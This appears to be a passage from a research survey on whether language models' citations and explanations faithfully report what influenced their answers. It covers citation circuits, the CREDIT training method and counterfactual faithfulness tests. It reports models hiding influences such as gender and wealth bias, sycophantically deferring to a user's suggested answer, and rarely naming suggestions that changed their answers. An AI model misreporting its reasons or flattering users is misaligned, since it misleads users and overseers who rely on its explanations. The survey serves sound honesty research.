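Abbas and colleagues also checked automatically whether the passages supported each answer, but this check was no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from those given from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so checking for support can't reveal the problem. This is true of ordinary prompts, but it doesn't explain their result. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for the 35 answers from memory contained the date in the answer, so a careful reader could have caught all 35. The automatic check apparently failed to detect the changed dates.

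Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to recognize answers from memory without editing the passages. The best signal was how much the documents changed the probability of the disputed token. It scored 0.79 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67. They conclude that even the best signal measures what a model knew rather than what it used.

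### How a model decides to cite

Editing the input doesn't reveal how a model decides to add a citation. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied that decision inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal states from one run into the other and measured how this shifted the model's preference between starting a citation and ending the sentence.

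Matching names mattered. The question mentions Uganda in both runs, but copying the internal state at that word from one run into the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The state at the answer was not among the most decisive. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers barely changed. They conclude that a process parallel to the one that produces the answer can determine whether the model cites.

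A citation that comes from matching names is still true if the model took "Kampala" from the document, because the document then caused the answer. But the same matching could also produce a citation when the model had recalled the capital from memory, so the citation would be weak evidence of where the answer came from. The detailed analysis covers whether one model cites a single document in very simple prompts, not which of several documents it would choose.

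### Naming a suggestion when, and only when, it mattered

Models can also state what their answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues tested such statements in October 2026 with eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each of 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions twice, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. They instructed the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone.

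They count a suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer but rarely gives it in four reruns without the suggestion. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
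| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

All eleven models scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.66. Nine of them rarely named a suggestion even when it had changed their answer, much as models in Eftekharizadeh's experiment rarely mentioned the expert's opinion. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 more often made the opposite error, naming many suggestions that had made no difference. A user learns little from either pattern about whether a model's agreement is independent.

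Suggestions changed each model's answer in only 126 to 396 of over 3,400 prompts, mostly on questions about misconceptions, so the results provide little evidence about questions that models find easy. They also don't generalize to other kinds of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but 92% of influential answer keys when Zhou and colleagues placed them in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

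### Training models to report dependence

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses the same reruns to correct a model's statements:

1. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer, and states what it relied on.
2. Four reruns without that information show whether it was influential.
3. A program keeps the model's reasoning and answer but replaces its closing statement with one that matches the reruns.
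4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected examples.

On a test set of 105 questions, CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model named none of the influential suggestions. Afterward, it missed 14% of them and wrongly named 14% of those that were not influential. On the 1,708 questions used for the frontier models, its accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.79.

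Practice in writing such statements doesn't explain the gain. When Zhou and colleagues paired each training example with a statement from another example chosen at random, accuracy stayed at 0.50. Telling the untrained model exactly when to name a suggestion raised accuracy only to 0.51. Another method, which trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, raised accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the statement the user sees.

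A model could also score well by naming the suggestion whenever its answer matches the suggestion. This rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the three main models' answers, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. The harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, and there the rule can score at most 0.50. Qwen3-8B scored 0.77 on these answers after training, so it had learned to do more than report agreement.

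The model may have learned partly to recognize questions that it can't answer alone. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence fairly well, scoring 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the model's statement raised the score to 0.87. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model observes its own computation, and a user who only needs an accurate statement may not care how the model arrives at it.

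The training transferred unevenly. Accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in the question's metadata, a type of information the model had not seen in training, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt. It rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when two sources supported conflicting answers.

### What happens with redundant sources?

Zhou and colleagues measure dependence, not internal reliance, so their rule labels both documents non-influential when either alone is enough to produce the answer. If developers used CREDIT on such prompts, the corrected statement would be "none". The instructions define "none" as answering from the model's own knowledge alone, so the training would teach the model to make a false statement.

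Removing the documents together would solve this. In the two-document example, the model gives the answer with a probability of 0.05 when both are missing, so there is about a 98.6% chance that at most one of four reruns will match. The pair would then count as influential, and the statement could name both documents as alternatives. But with five documents, testing every group would take 124 reruns for each answer, four for each of the 31 possible groups.

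We don't know how a model trained with CREDIT would respond to duplicate documents. Most of its training prompts contained a single piece of information, so it may have learned to judge whether it could have answered without any. It might then name both documents, which would be wrong under Zhou and colleagues' rule but more helpful to a reader.

### Do explanations mention what changed the answer?

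Explanations in ordinary sentences don't list sources in a fixed format, so researchers check whether the explanations mention something known to affect the answer. In a simple version that Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023, researchers insert a word into the input. If the answer changes, the model's explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) identified two weaknesses of this test. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation. The test also ignores the size of the shift in probability, so an answer that goes from 49% to 51% may count as changed, while one that goes from 1% to 49% doesn't.

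Their correlational counterfactual test measures the shift with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion. In one example, a text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to judge whether the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" gave a TVD of 0.7, and the model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny.

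The score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word:

CCT = [(mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / standard deviation of TVD] × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

Suppose four inserted words have TVDs of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two, the score is 0.96. If they mention only the first and the last, it is 0.19. If they repeat every word, there are no unmentioned words to compare with, so this strategy doesn't improve the model's score.

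The table compares the two tests for the largest Llama 2 model, which gave its answer first and then explained it.

| Task | Unfaithful by the earlier test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence violates common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The multiple-choice explanations look best on the earlier test and worst on the new one. They tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention influential words along with many others.

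*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) replaces the TVD with a record of whether the answer changed. The new scores account for most of the variation in the original ones, so comparing influential words with uninfluential ones seems to matter more than measuring the exact size of each shift.

Siegel and colleagues inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, and they counted a word as mentioned only if the word itself or a form of it appeared in the explanation. The test also doesn't check whether the explanation's reasoning is sound. An explanation that cites "joyous" counts as mentioning the inserted word, even though "joyous" is a poor reason to think that a horse isn't scrawny.

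### Changing concepts instead of words

Explanations usually refer to ideas, such as a job applicant's age, rather than individual words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it picked the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

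To find such patterns systematically, they have a second language model list the concepts in a question and write versions that change or remove one concept at a time. They collect 50 responses to each version and compute two numbers for each concept:

- The causal effect is the average difference between the answer probabilities for the changed and original questions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
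- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. Each question has few concepts, so a statistical model pools information from the whole dataset.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who volunteer for a bake sale. One man asks for help with the measurements, and the other checks the oven. The model has to answer which man is generally incompetent or that this can't be determined.

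| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the man couldn't be determined, explaining that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. They suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid judgments about social groups, and that its explanations hid this influence.

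The faithfulness score can also hide a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, although its explanations almost never cite the men's wealth, which had the second-largest effect. A user worried about bias should therefore check each concept as well as the score.

Across 30 questions on social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models reliably with so few questions, and all three models are now old.

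The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, changing one may have little effect because the other remains. An explanation that cites both would then look unfaithful, even if the model used both. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together, as one would with duplicate documents.

### Training explanations to predict behavior

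In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) use attribution scores for each input token to adjust the model's attention while it writes an explanation. They report that this makes explanations more faithful without any training. The explanations then depend on how accurate the scores are.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead train models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict their behavior. In the main version, the prompt contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer:

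1. The model answers the question with and without the cue, and writes out its reasoning.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

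In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model answered "no" without acknowledging the user's influence. After training, it still deferred to the user and answered "no", but it first argued that eating the donut was wrong and then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

Hase and Potts report that the simulator's detection of cue influence improved by 35 points. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it went from detecting 12% of influential cues to detecting 87%, with less than 3% false alarms.

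The training worked less well on other changes. When the second prompt was a related question instead of the same question without a cue, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers, not more informative reasoning. The training also helped less with cues against an answer. Qwen3-235B's detection score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The training seems to teach models to report familiar kinds of influence more than to explain their answers in general.

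The written reasoning comes before the answer, so training may change how the model reaches the answer as well as how it describes the process. A model that writes "I will adjust my response" may then do so partly because it wrote that. The statement would be true of the trained model, even if the original model had deferred to the user in some other way. CREDIT's statement comes after the answer, so it can't affect that answer.
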